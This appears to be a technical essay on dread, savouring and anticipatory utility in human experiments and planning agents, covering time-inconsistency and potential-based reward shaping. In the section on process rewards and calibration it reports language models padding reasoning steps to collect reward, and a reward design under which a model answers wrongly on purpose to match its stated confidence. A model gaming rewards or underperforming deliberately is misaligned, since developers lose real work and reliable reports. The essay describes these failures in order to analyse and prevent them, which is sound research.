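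Loewenstein thought that $\alpha$ could be changed deliberately. Some American school districts sent pupils down a ramp in a wheeled chair that stopped abruptly at 5 miles per hour, to show them what a car crash feels like. The ride conveys little information about the risk of an accident, so he interpreted it as an attempt to make pupils dread having one. Savouring may help people save in a similar way. Some heads of families told interviewers that they could not save for retirement in the abstract but could save for a retirement flat.

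### Experiments with real pain

Loewenstein answered the objection that his questions were hypothetical by citing laboratory studies from the 1960s, in which people also tended to choose to get a real shock sooner rather than later. Rats did the same in a 1959 experiment, and other rats had raised heart rates and blood pressure while they waited for a shock.

In *Neurobiological Substrates of Dread* (2006), Gregory Berns and colleagues scanned the brains of volunteers waiting for electric shocks. Some volunteers chose a stronger shock sooner over a weaker one later. Discounting can't explain this choice, because the later shock was already weaker and discounting would make it seem even less bad.

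In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013) measured how dread of pain depends on the length of the wait. Volunteers chose between different numbers of moderately painful shocks to the hand, at different times up to about 15 minutes ahead, and then received the shocks they chose. The later option had more shocks in half the choices and fewer in the other half, so a person who cared only about the number of shocks would pick the later option half the time. The 33 volunteers who found the shocks unpleasant picked the later option 29% of the time. They took the larger number of shocks in about a third of all choices.

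People varied widely around this average. Eight of the 33 chose the sooner pain every time, whatever the number of shocks. Of the other 25, twelve tended to choose sooner pain, four tended to choose later pain and seven ignored the delay. The last two preferred the sooner pain when the two times were close together and the later pain when they were far apart. Loewenstein's model predicts this switch when a pain can be put off for long enough.

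Story and colleagues compared several equations for dread. An equation with a fixed amount of dread for any wait fitted the choices better than one with no dread, and one with a constant amount per unit of time fitted better still. In the best-fitting equation, dread rises exponentially as the pain approaches, as Loewenstein had assumed. Unlike his model, it did not discount the dread itself, which is unsurprising on a timescale of fifteen minutes. In a second experiment, on hypothetical dental appointments up to eight months away, delay again made pain worse, but each further delay added less.

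The wording of the choice also mattered. In half the trials, the researchers described the shocks as relief, a reduction from an expected maximum, instead of as an increase from a baseline. The volunteers chose sooner pain less often in these trials, although the shocks and their timing were the same. One weakness of the design is that other shocks kept arriving during the wait, so choosing the sooner option never gave anyone a period free of dread.

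Control over timing may also affect dread. In *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, people who had to do an effortful task on a specific date preferred an intermediate delay to the longest one. In a later experiment with deadlines for effort or punishment, people preferred longer delays. The researchers suggest that dread depends less on how unpleasant the event is than on whether it comes at a fixed time the person cannot control.

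All these experiments measure choices, and choosing sooner pain does not show what the wait feels like. *Social discounting of pain* distinguishes two uses of "dread", one for a state of mind or body and one for the negative utility that waiting adds to an option. It defines dread purely by behaviour, as a label for choosing the sooner pain.

### Why dread outweighs savouring

In Loewenstein's basic model, savouring and dread are symmetric, but later studies found dread to be much stronger. In *Kisses vs. Shocks*, Hardisty and Weber (2011) reported that thinking about a future bad event affects people more than thinking about a future good one, even after controlling for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

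*Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread* (2020) explains why savouring is weaker than dread. People enjoy imagining a coming pleasure but dislike waiting for it. The two feelings partly cancel, so the net utility of anticipation is only slightly positive. With a coming pain, people dislike both imagining it and waiting for it, so the two feelings add up.

They tested this on 168 undergraduates with jellybeans that tasted either good or disgusting. As Big Think describes the study, the students somewhat enjoyed anticipating the good flavour but did not like waiting for it, and they disliked everything about waiting for the bad one. They most often chose to eat either kind at once. In the model, impatience lowers the effective $\alpha$ for a pleasure, and if $\alpha$ falls below $r$, the person takes the pleasure immediately. A higher $\alpha$ for the pain gives a reason to take the pain immediately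 too. This result does not necessarily contradict the students who wanted to wait for a film star's kiss, since a jellybean gives a person much less to imagine.

The asymmetry can also explain the sign effect, the finding that people discount future gains more steeply than future losses. Dread makes a delayed loss worse, which offsets much of the benefit of delay, while savouring does little to make up for the delay of a gain. *Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread* describes choices between pairs of glasses. One group could pay \$122 now, or pay \$142 now and receive \$30 in a month. Another could pay \$122 now and \$30 in a month, or \$142 now. In both cases the buyer could spend an extra \$20 now to be \$30 better off in a month, but the prospect of a bill influenced choices more than the prospect of a rebate.

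If anticipation causes the sign effect, the effect should be weaker for events in the past, which nobody is waiting for. *The Sign Effect in Past and Future Discounting* found this pattern across six studies with 1,077 participants in total. The studies also ruled out several other explanations, including loss aversion and uncertainty about the future.

A field test is less convincing. The team ran two Facebook advertisements for retirement planning, and Medical Xpress' *Get it over with, or procrastinate?* (2020) reports that the one beginning "Worried about retirement expenses?" had a 43% higher click-through rate than the one beginning "Looking forward to retirement benefits?" An alarming headline may attract clicks for reasons unrelated to the utility of waiting.

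### Dread and savouring in a household survey

*Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences* (Dawson and Johnson, 2026) looked for the same asymmetry in everyday life. It used 17 annual waves of the British Household Panel Survey, with 125,026 sets of answers from 13,969 people. Each year the survey asked people whether they expected to be better off, worse off or about the same financially in a year's time, and how their finances compared with a year earlier. The survey also measured well-being with a 12-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Dawson and Johnson compared each person's well-being across years, controlling for their circumstances in each year and the one after.

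In years when people expected to be worse off, their well-being was 0.58 points lower than when they expected no change. When they expected to be better off, it was only 0.09 points higher. By this measure, dread is about six times as strong as savouring. Changes that had already happened had larger effects. Becoming worse off lowered well-being by 1.06 points and becoming better off raised it by 0.52, a ratio of about two. Dawson and Johnson conclude that loss aversion accounts for a factor of two in the sixfold difference, and that dread itself is about three times as powerful as savouring.

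The factor of six is uncertain because the estimate for savouring is close to zero. The 95% confidence interval for savouring runs from 0.03 to 0.16, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 22 even if the estimate for dread were exact. Causation may also run the other way, since a person who feels low for some other reason may be more pessimistic about their finances.

If dread is stronger than savouring, it should make people avoid risks and want to settle them quickly. Dawson and Johnson illustrate this with a coin toss that wins or loses \$100 after three periods. Suppose each period of waiting adds 5% of the possible gain as savouring and 10% of the possible loss as dread, each weighted by its probability of one half. Savouring is then worth 7.5 and dread −15, so this fair bet has a total value of −7.5. The person would be indifferent to the same bet with no wait, but the wait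 makes it as unattractive as an immediate toss that wins \$85 or loses \$100.

The survey results fit this prediction, but the effects are small. Dawson and Johnson calculated each person's asymmetry from the earlier waves and compared it with answers the person gave later. Among 6,839 people, those whose asymmetry was one standard deviation higher scored on average 0.13 points lower on willingness to take risks, measured from 1 to 10. Among 4,173 people, those with the same difference in asymmetry scored about one point lower on a 100-point patience scale. That scale consisted of statements about diet, money, chores and long-term goals, so it measured general self-control, not just how people feel about waiting for an uncertain outcome.

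Personality accounts for part of the link. People who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency towards frequent and intense negative emotions, had more asymmetric anticipation, took fewer risks and were less patient. When Dawson and Johnson controlled for both personality and loss aversion, the link with risk was no longer statistically significant, while the link with patience weakened but remained. This is hard to interpret because a strong tendency to dread may be part of neuroticism, in which case controlling for neuroticism would remove some of the effect they were trying to measure.

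## What an agent does when expecting a reward is itself rewarding

In Loewenstein's model, a person picks a date for the event once and keeps to it. A planning agent can usually reconsider at every step, which causes trouble when waiting is itself rewarding.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 10 at any step. Its discount factor is 0.9, and each step of waiting pays it 0.2 times the discounted reward ahead. If the agent plans to wait $n$ steps, the savouring at step $t$ is $0.2 \times 10 \times 0.9^{\,n-t}$. Discounting that payment back to the start multiplies it by $0.9^t$, so every step of waiting adds the same amount, $0.2 \times 10 \times 0.9^n$. The whole plan is worth

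$$10 \times 0.9^n\,(1 + 0.2n).$$

| Steps of waiting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the plan | 10.00 | 10.80 | 11.34 | 11.81 | 11.81 | 11.19 | 10.04 | 9.60 |

The best plan is to wait four or five steps and then take the reward.

### A reward the agent never takes

Four steps later, the savouring from those steps is in the past and no choice can change it. The reward is still 10 and the agent can still take it at any time, so the table is the same as it was at the start. The agent decides to wait another four steps. It makes the same decision every time it replans, so it never takes the reward.

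The agent is time-inconsistent even though it discounts exponentially and so meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. Their result covers agents whose reward at each step depends on what has happened by then, but here the payoff from waiting also depends on what the agent expects to do later.

The agent receives 1.31 of savouring at every step. By its own accounting, this adds up to 13.12, more than the 11.81 it would get by carrying out its plan. But it never collects the reward of 10, which is what its designer wanted. The savouring also depends on a forecast that turns out false every time, and an agent that learned from its past forecasts would stop believing it.

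For an agent that correctly predicts its own behaviour, neither always waiting nor always taking the reward is still the best choice once the agent expects to do it. If it expects to always wait, it has no coming reward to savour, so waiting is worth 0 and it should take the 10 now. But if it expects to take the reward at the next opportunity, waiting one step is worth 10.8, so it should wait.

### A game between successive selves

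One answer is consistent planning, with the self at each step as a separate player. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended the standard theory of choice under risk to agents that have feelings about an outcome before they know it. Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Quickest Change Detection of Time Inconsistent Anticipatory Agents. Human-Sensor and Cyber-Physical Systems*, rewrites their model as a decision process with two steps. The agent takes action $a_1$ in state $s_1$, the world moves to state $s_2$, and the agent takes action $a_2$. At step 1 the agent also has a psychological state:

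$$z_1 = \phi\bigl(s_1,\; a_1,\; \{\,p(a_2 = a \mid s_1, a_1, \mu_2)\,\}\bigr)$$

Here $\mu_2$ is the rule the agent will use to choose an action at step 2, and the curly brackets hold the probability of each possible action. The function $\phi$ turns all this into something like a level of anxiety. The agent's objective is to maximise the expected value of $r_1(z_1) + r_2(s_2, a_2, a_1)$.

The reward $r_1$ is unusual because it depends on the probabilities of the agent's own later actions. By step 2 the agent has already received $r_1$, so it picks the action that maximises $r_2$ alone. A different action might have made $r_1$ larger if the agent had expected it, but the later self has no reason to consider that. The ordinary Bellman equation therefore fails. In the extended Bellman equation, which replaces it, the agent works out what its step-2 self will do in each state and puts the resulting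 probabilities into $z_1$ before choosing $a_1$. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each self does the best it can given what later selves will actually do.

The same method solves the puzzle of the 10. Suppose the agent's last chance to take the reward is at step 24, so the self at that step takes it. The selves at steps 13 to 23 wait until then, since waiting up to 11 steps is worth more than 10. The self at step 12 would have to wait 12 steps, which is worth only 9.60, so it takes the reward. By the same reasoning, the selves at steps 1 to 11 would wait for step 12, and the self at step 0 takes the reward immediately.

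This agent earns 10, although waiting four steps would be worth 11.81. It can't follow that plan because its self at step 4 would keep waiting until step 12. It would give up as much as 1.81 for a device that forced it to take the reward at step 4. If the last chance to take the reward came at step 28 instead of step 24, the agent would take it at step 4 without giving anything up, because the selves that take the reward would then be those at steps 28, 16 and 4.

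If the agent has no last chance to take the reward, it can't reason backward from one. There are then twelve equilibria in which every twelfth self would take the reward, one for each possible starting point, and their values range from 10 to 11.81. Krishnamurthy notes that time-inconsistent problems typically have several equilibria with different values. In an ordinary decision process, several policies may tie for best, but they all have the same value.

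Krishnamurthy also adapts a gambling example from Caplin and Leahy. An agent can stake an amount $a$ on a fair coin. It dislikes risk, so the stake lowers the expected utility of its final wealth by $\beta a^2$, and if only final wealth counted it would stake nothing. But the stake also gives it $\alpha(u_A + a - \beta a^2)$ of excitement before the toss, where $u_A$ is the thrill of betting at all. If it bets, its best stake is

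$$a^* = \frac{\alpha}{2(1+\alpha)\beta},$$

or about 16.7 when $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.01$. Just before the toss the excitement is over, and the agent would cancel the bet if it could. If it knew it could cancel, there would be no suspense to enjoy, so the bet is only worth making if it is binding.

A non-refundable deposit is a weaker kind of commitment, because the agent can still forfeit the money later if an alternative turns out to be good enough. In another of Krishnamurthy's examples, the agent can pay any part of a deposit on an option it may choose later. Under some conditions on the payoffs, it pays either the full deposit or nothing, depending on how much weight it gives to anticipation. Krishnamurthy applies the same equations to an automated defence system that decides how much effort to spend tracking a target it may later intercept, so the "psychological" state need not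 be a feeling.

### Inconsistency with unchanged preferences

It might seem that the two selves disagree because they want different things, one counting the savouring and the other ignoring it. Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, shows that they can have identical preferences and still get a bad result. One of his examples is a restaurant-goer whose utility depends on the meal they expected and the meal they eat:

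| | Eats a light meal | Eats a rich meal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected a light meal | 2 | 3 |
| Expected a rich meal | 0 | 1 |

A diner who expects a light meal and eats one gets a reward of 2, the most that an accurate expectation can give. But once they expect a light meal, eating the rich one gives 3, so they order it. A diner who knows they will do this expects the rich meal from the start, eats it and gets 1. When ordering, the diner cares about their earlier expectation as much as they did when they formed it, but can no longer change it.

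Kőszegi uses the term "personal equilibrium" for choices and correct expectations that fit together in this way. Options a person never takes can affect this equilibrium. In one example, an athlete recovering from knee surgery will train hard alone only if hiring a trainer is also an option. The athlete doesn't hire one, but knowing they could rules out the pessimistic expectation under which they would give up.

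Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, so it isn't designed to find equilibria like these. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, offer a method that works backwards from the final step and prove that it reaches an equilibrium. They tested it on an investment problem that trades off average return against variance. They also warn that modifying a consistent objective may make it inconsistent.

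### Getting a loss over with

Dread changes the signs but doesn't simply mirror the result. Suppose the agent must accept a loss of 10 at some step up to step 20, and each step of waiting costs it 0.2 times the discounted loss ahead. At step 0, taking the loss immediately is worth −10 and waiting until step 20 is worth −6.08, so a naive agent plans to wait. At step 9, waiting until step 20 is worth −10.04, so the agent takes the loss then, 11 steps earlier than it planned.

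An agent that foresees its own choices takes the loss at step 0. At step 19, it would rather lose 10 immediately than wait one more step, which is worth −10.8. At step 18, it knows it will take the loss at the next step, so it faces the same comparison and takes the loss then instead. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, however late the deadline is. The agent with foresight does worse than the naive agent, whose total, including the dread it felt along the way, is −6.06, because for nine steps it dreads a loss that it thinks is further off than it is.

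People don't seem to reason like this, since participants in the procrastination experiments preferred to put off an unpleasant task when they had a deadline. Krishnamurthy doubts that people solve such games and treats the models as a way to generate the patterns in their choices.

### Bonuses that cancel out

The corridor agent that received 1.5 for each step it waited in D had a simpler problem. It received this reward whether or not it ever left, so waiting forever was worth 15, compared with 10 for leaving. That plan is consistent, but it is useless to a designer who wants the agent to reach the exit. Reward shaping, which adds bonuses to help an agent learn faster, can create the same problem.

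Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids it. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising it looks. On each step from $s$ to $s'$ the agent receives its normal reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run through states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_N$, the discounted bonuses add up to

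$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\bigr] = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because each potential in the middle appears twice with the same weight $\gamma^i$, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. If the final state has a potential of 0, the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. All runs from $s_0$ lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

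The same holds for each single decision. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of action $a$ in state $s$ if the agent acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation $Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,]$. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right, gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\bigl(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\bigr)\Bigr].$$

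This is the Bellman equation for the agent with the bonus, whose action values are therefore $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Every action available in $s$ loses the same $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the paper, adds that the shift is the same under any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

A bonus of $\Phi(s)$ alone has no subtracted term to cancel it. Suppose the potential in the corridor measures progress from the start, with values of 0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C, 3 for D and 0 for the exit. The table gives the value of four plans for an agent standing in D.

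| Plan from D | No bonus | Bonus of Φ(s) per step | Bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 10.0 | 13.0 | 7.0 |
| Wait one step, then leave | 9.0 | 14.7 | 6.0 |
| Go back to C, return and leave | 8.1 | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Wait forever | 0.0 | 30.0 | −3.0 |

With the simple bonus, the agent does best by never leaving. With the potential-based bonus, every plan is worth exactly 3 less than before.

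Loitering has happened in practice. Klassen quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Ng and colleagues trace such failures to bonuses that don't come from a potential. They also prove that no other kind of bonus is safe in every environment, so a designer who uses a bonus that doesn't come from a potential has to know something about the task.

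If the potential equals the agent's own value estimate, the shaped reward $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$ is the TD error. An agent in B that steps left then loses 1.54 immediately, instead of finding out at the exit that it arrived late. Wiewiora (2011) proves that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates throughout as one without them that starts with the potential as its initial action values. The bonus therefore works as an initial forecast rather than an extra payoff. With savouring, nothing is subtracted when the wait ends, so the agent keeps the reward it received while waiting.

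The potential needn't be accurate, but it must be 0 at the end of a run. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The agent receives $100 + 10\gamma$ for entering the first and $1000\gamma$ for entering the second, so it prefers the second whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1, even though that state has no real reward. A time limit can cause the same error, since it makes whatever state the agent has reached a final one. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to 0 wherever a run stops.

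### Rewarding progress and confidence

Developers who train language models to reason often use process rewards, which score each step of a solution as well as the final answer. Suppose the score for a step is the estimated chance that the solution will end correctly. If the estimate stays at 0.7, the model earns 7 points for ten steps that are true but make no progress, and only 1 point for the correct answer. If the developer instead rewards only the change in the estimate, a step that makes no progress earns nothing and a mistake loses points immediately. The developer must also subtract the last estimate from the reward when the model gives its answer.

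Models do learn to pad their answers. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained on process rewards, produced unnecessary reasoning steps or nonsense. One of its remedies limits the total reward. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that adding up the rewards for each step led a model to write more and more thinking steps instead of solving the problem. It also found models that put everything into a single step because the baseline used to compare answers penalised those with more steps, a fault that potential-based bonuses would not fix.

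Giving each bonus only once partly solves the problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a single bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but can still change which route is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) says that the guarantee survives changes to the potential during training, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that it no longer applies directly if the potential is updated along with the policy. The formula in *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives each step its own potential. For the guarantee to hold, the potential added on arrival at a step must be the same one subtracted on departure. If a designer updates the potential between those two moments, the terms no longer cancel.

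Confidence is riskier to reward, especially when it is the only reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained a small model on five signals derived from its own outputs, such as its certainty or the agreement among its answers, and concluded that such training eventually collapses whatever the settings. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Shaping can't fix this, because it preserves the original objective, which here is confidence.

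Rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately can also make its answers worse. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and Motani, 2026) studies models that give an answer and state how confident they are in it. It shows that a badly designed reward can encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose so that its stated confidence is accurate, and that this can happen on practical datasets.

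For example, suppose the reward is 1 minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that tries a question, has a 60% chance of being right, and states 60% confidence has an expected reward of 0.76. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% confidence, it gets 1. Adding 0.5 for a correct answer makes trying better only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%, while adding 1 makes trying better whenever the model has any chance of being right.

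## Choosing whether to know what is coming

An exam candidate may be able to look up their mark today or wait for a letter on Friday, but the mark is the same either way. An agent that cares only about its total reward gains nothing from such news unless it can act on it.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of receiving a reward of 1 at the end of a wait. If it learns the outcome early, it expects 1 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 0.5. If it doesn't, it expects 0.5 throughout the wait. Early news would help only if the agent could act on it. For example, if it could leave immediately for a reward of 0.3, it would do so whenever the news was bad, and its expected reward would rise to 0.65.

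Savouring doesn't make early news more valuable as long as it is proportional to the probability of the reward. Suppose a reward worth 1 has a 50% chance of arriving, and savouring it over the whole wait would add 0.5 if it were certain. With early news, the agent gets 1.5 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 0.75. Without it, the agent savours half as strongly and gets 0.25, plus an expected reward of 0.5, which is also 0.75. Loewenstein's model therefore can't explain why anyone would want to know early.

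People and animals often want to know what reward is coming. Macaques waiting for a large or small drink of water prefer a target that reveals the size in advance, although their choice doesn't affect the drink. Pigeons will even give up food for this information. In a 1990 experiment, some pigeons passed up guaranteed food for a 50% chance of food with an early signal of the outcome, but only when the wait was long.

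### When surprise adds to anticipation

*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (Iigaya, Story and colleagues, 2016) proposed that surprise makes anticipation stronger. The idea came from the pigeons. After a signal that they would get food they had been unsure of getting, some of the birds pecked enthusiastically for the rest of the wait, but they were much calmer after a signal for food they had expected all along.

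In the model, a signal that a reward $R$ will arrive after a delay $T$ has the value

$$Q = (\eta_0 + c\,|\delta|)\,A + R\,e^{-rT}, \qquad A = \frac{R}{\nu - r}\bigl(e^{-rT} - e^{-\nu T}\bigr).$$

The last term of $Q$ is the discounted reward, with $r$ as the discount rate. $A$ is the savouring over the whole wait, in the same form as in Loewenstein's model, with $\nu$ as the rate at which anticipation fades with distance. The new part is the weight on $A$, which starts at $\eta_0$ and grows with $|\delta|$, the size of the TD error when the signal appears. The constant $c$ sets how strongly this surprise raises the weight. The surprise is brief, but it raises anticipation until the reward arrives. The model ignores the sign of the error so that bad news strengthens dread instead of turning it into savouring.

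The definition is circular, because the surprise depends on the value of the signal and the value depends on the surprise. If the reward has probability $q$ and its absence is worth 0, the two are consistent when

$$Q = \frac{\eta_0 A + R\,e^{-rT}}{1 - (1-q)\,c\,A}.$$

The table applies this to an undiscounted reward of 1, with $\eta_0 = c = 1$. More savouring corresponds to a longer wait.

| Savouring of a certain reward over the wait | 50% chance, no news | 50% chance, early news | Certain reward |
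|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1.2 | 1.10 | 2.75 | 2.20 |

In the middle row, good news is worth 2. The agent expected 1 on average, so the surprise is 1, which doubles the savouring from 0.5 to 1. In the bottom row, the agent prefers a 50% chance of reward with early news to a certain reward, as some of the pigeons did. The certain reward brings no surprise to boost its savouring.

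If the savouring in this example reached 2, the denominator would be 0 and surprise would reinforce itself without limit. The team suggests this runaway boosting might contribute to addiction and compulsive gambling. A version in which the boost levels off avoids the problem and makes similar predictions about choices.

### Waiting for a picture

In their first experiment, Iigaya and colleagues had 14 heterosexual men choose between two coloured targets. Either target gave a 50% chance of seeing a picture of an attractive woman after a delay, but only one was followed immediately by a symbol showing whether the picture would come. The researchers used pictures because participants could enjoy them right away, unlike money. The men had no clear preference at delays of 2.5 and 7.5 seconds, but at 20 and 40 seconds they preferred the target that let them know in advance.

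A second experiment, with 31 men, varied the delay randomly from trial to trial and labelled the targets "Find out now" and "Keep it secret". It gave the same result, so the order of the delays in the first experiment probably doesn't explain the preference.

The model fitted the first experiment's choices better than versions without boosting or without anticipation. Unexpectedly, the fit suggested that the men treated a missing picture as about as bad as a picture was good. In the fitted model, their dread of no picture built up only in the last few seconds, while savouring started much earlier. The two roughly cancelled out at short delays, and savouring outweighed dread at long ones. Loewenstein's survey had suggested the opposite, that people dread things further ahead than they savour them, but it asked about an electric shock, which is very different from a missing picture.

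Neither experiment tested whether the men would give up pictures for advance news, as the pigeons had given up food. The delays were also too short to test another prediction, that the preference should disappear once discounting outweighs savouring. The researchers calculated that this would happen only with delays of more than 135 seconds.

A dislike of uncertainty could also explain why people want news more when the wait is longer. The best evidence against this comes from a 2017 study in which Zhu, Xiang and Ludvig ran the same task with unpleasant outcomes. People avoided early news, although waiting without it left them just as uncertain as when the outcomes were pleasant.

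### Looking for anticipation in the brain

In *The value of what's to come* (2020), Iigaya, Hauser and colleagues repeated the task with 39 men in a brain scanner. Before each choice, the men saw the probability of a picture (0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.95) and the delay (1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 seconds). They again preferred early news more strongly at longer delays. Probability had no clear effect on average, though individuals differed.

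The researchers fitted the model to each man's choices and used it to predict his anticipatory utility at each moment of the wait. They then looked for brain activity that rose and fell with it. Expected reward and anticipatory utility both tend to rise as a reward approaches, so the researchers included both in one regression to separate their effects. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that many studies have linked to value, tracked anticipatory utility but not expected reward. Expected reward matched activity in part of the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain.

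Activity in two other regions matched other parts of the model. In the midbrain, where many dopamine neurons lie, activity followed the TD error when the news arrived. The match was closer when the error included anticipation as well as the reward itself. The hippocampus, which is important for memory and for imagining the future, responded to the size of the surprise and stayed more active through the wait after good news. In the model, anticipation stays high only if a signal like this lasts.

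These results depend on the model, because nobody can measure anticipatory utility directly. A region whose activity matches the predicted curve might be tracking something else with a similar shape. The researchers ruled out a steady ramp and a constant expected value. They also scrambled the timing of the predicted curve many times and repeated the analysis, to check that two slowly changing signals were not matching by chance. But they could not control what the men thought about while waiting, and they note that the equations allow other psychological interpretations.

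The evidence is also correlational. As with a probe in a neural network, finding a quantity in brain activity doesn't show that the brain uses it to choose. The study's closest evidence of such use was that men whose choices implied stronger boosting also had stronger coupling between the hippocampus and the prefrontal area, but the correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation. A study that changed dopamine levels or hippocampal activity would be a better test.

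### Refusing bad news

The same equations explain why an agent might refuse to be warned. Suppose it faces a 50% chance of a loss of 1, and a certain loss would cause 0.5 of dread during the wait. The values are the negatives of those in the table's middle row, −0.75 without news and −1.00 with it. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.25 of reward to stay ignorant, and would accept a warning only if acting on it saved more than 0.25.

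An agent that refuses news still has correct beliefs about the odds. It could go further and believe that a bad outcome is less likely than it is. Brunnermeier and Parker, in *Optimal Expectations* (2005), worked out how optimistic a person should be if expecting good things is itself enjoyable. In their two-period model, a person chooses an action in the first period and experiences its outcome in the second. Well-being is

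$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{E}[u] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,E[u],$$

where $\hat{E}[u]$ is the utility the person expects and $E[u]$ is the average utility they will really get. The person chooses the action that looks best given their beliefs. The optimal beliefs are those that make $W$ as large as possible, taking into account the actions they lead to.

For example, suppose a project returns 2 for every unit of effort, and $a$ units of effort cost $a^2/2$. A person who forecasts a return of $m$ per unit puts in $m$ units. Let anticipation count half as much as the outcome. (With equal weights, the best forecast in this example would have no upper limit.)

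| Forecast return per unit | Actual payoff | Anticipatory utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (correct) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2.2 | 1.98 | 1.21 | 3.19 |
| 3.0 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 4.0 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 5.0 | −2.50 | 6.25 | 3.75 |

Overestimating the return by 10% reduces the payoff by only 1%, because effort near the best level is nearly as good as the best. But it increases anticipation by 21%. Brunnermeier and Parker show that small biases usually bring a first-order gain and only a second-order loss. In the example, the best forecast is twice the true return, which leaves the person with no payoff.

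In the investment model, people put more into a risky asset than its returns justify, or bet against it when they should buy. They may also buy something that loses money on average, such as a lottery ticket, if it offers a small chance of a very large gain. They can misjudge the odds of an event but can't believe in one that is impossible, so they can't look forward to winning the lottery unless they buy a ticket.

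Correct beliefs are optimal in this theory only if anticipation doesn't count towards well-being. The theory also predicts that people will be more realistic when mistakes do more harm, which is easier to test.

### Planning that stops at a loss

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied a way of ignoring bad prospects that people used no less often when it lost them more. They gave 46 volunteers a game with six boxes on a screen. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and each move won or lost a known amount. The volunteers had to plan two to eight moves at a time, so there were up to 256 sequences to consider.

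Some moves brought a large loss (70, 100 or 140, depending on the group) that could lead to a gain of 140. A path with a loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140 is worth 70 overall, but a planner that stops looking ahead at the loss values the path at −70 and chooses another.

The best of several models of the volunteers' planning assumed that they sometimes stopped evaluating a path at any point, but were more likely to stop after a large loss. This held for 40 of the 46 people. The volunteers also weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but that did not explain the effect. They could still accept a large loss at the start of a short sequence, but more often missed the gain behind a loss that came late in a long one.

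When the loss was 140, volunteers who stopped considering a path at that point could still reach the best total, because an equally good path always avoided the loss. When the loss was 70, stopping there greatly reduced the total they could reach, yet they were no less likely to do it. Huys and colleagues conclude that stopping is a reflex triggered by the loss, and that it usually saves effort by reducing the number of paths to consider.

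Stopping at a loss resembles refusing bad news, but it is weak evidence that people protect themselves from dread, because nobody measured whether stopping made the volunteers feel better. It also doesn't fit the theory of optimal expectations well, since the tendency did not weaken when it lost them more reward. A planner that stops at a loss isn't necessarily optimistic, because it ignores later gains as well as later losses.

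### Why an agent might deceive itself

The general argument for self-deception needs no human psychology. It has five premises:

1. Part of the agent's reward at each step depends on what it expects at that step.
2. The agent can do something that raises its expectations without improving the outcome.
3. It can foresee this effect.
4. When it compares plans, it counts the reward from its later expectations in full, however it came to have them.
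5. This extra reward is larger than the cost of the worse decisions that follow.

If all five premises hold, distorting its expectations makes the agent better off by its own measure. An ordinary value estimate, such as the corridor agent's, doesn't meet the first premise, so distorting it can only hurt the agent.

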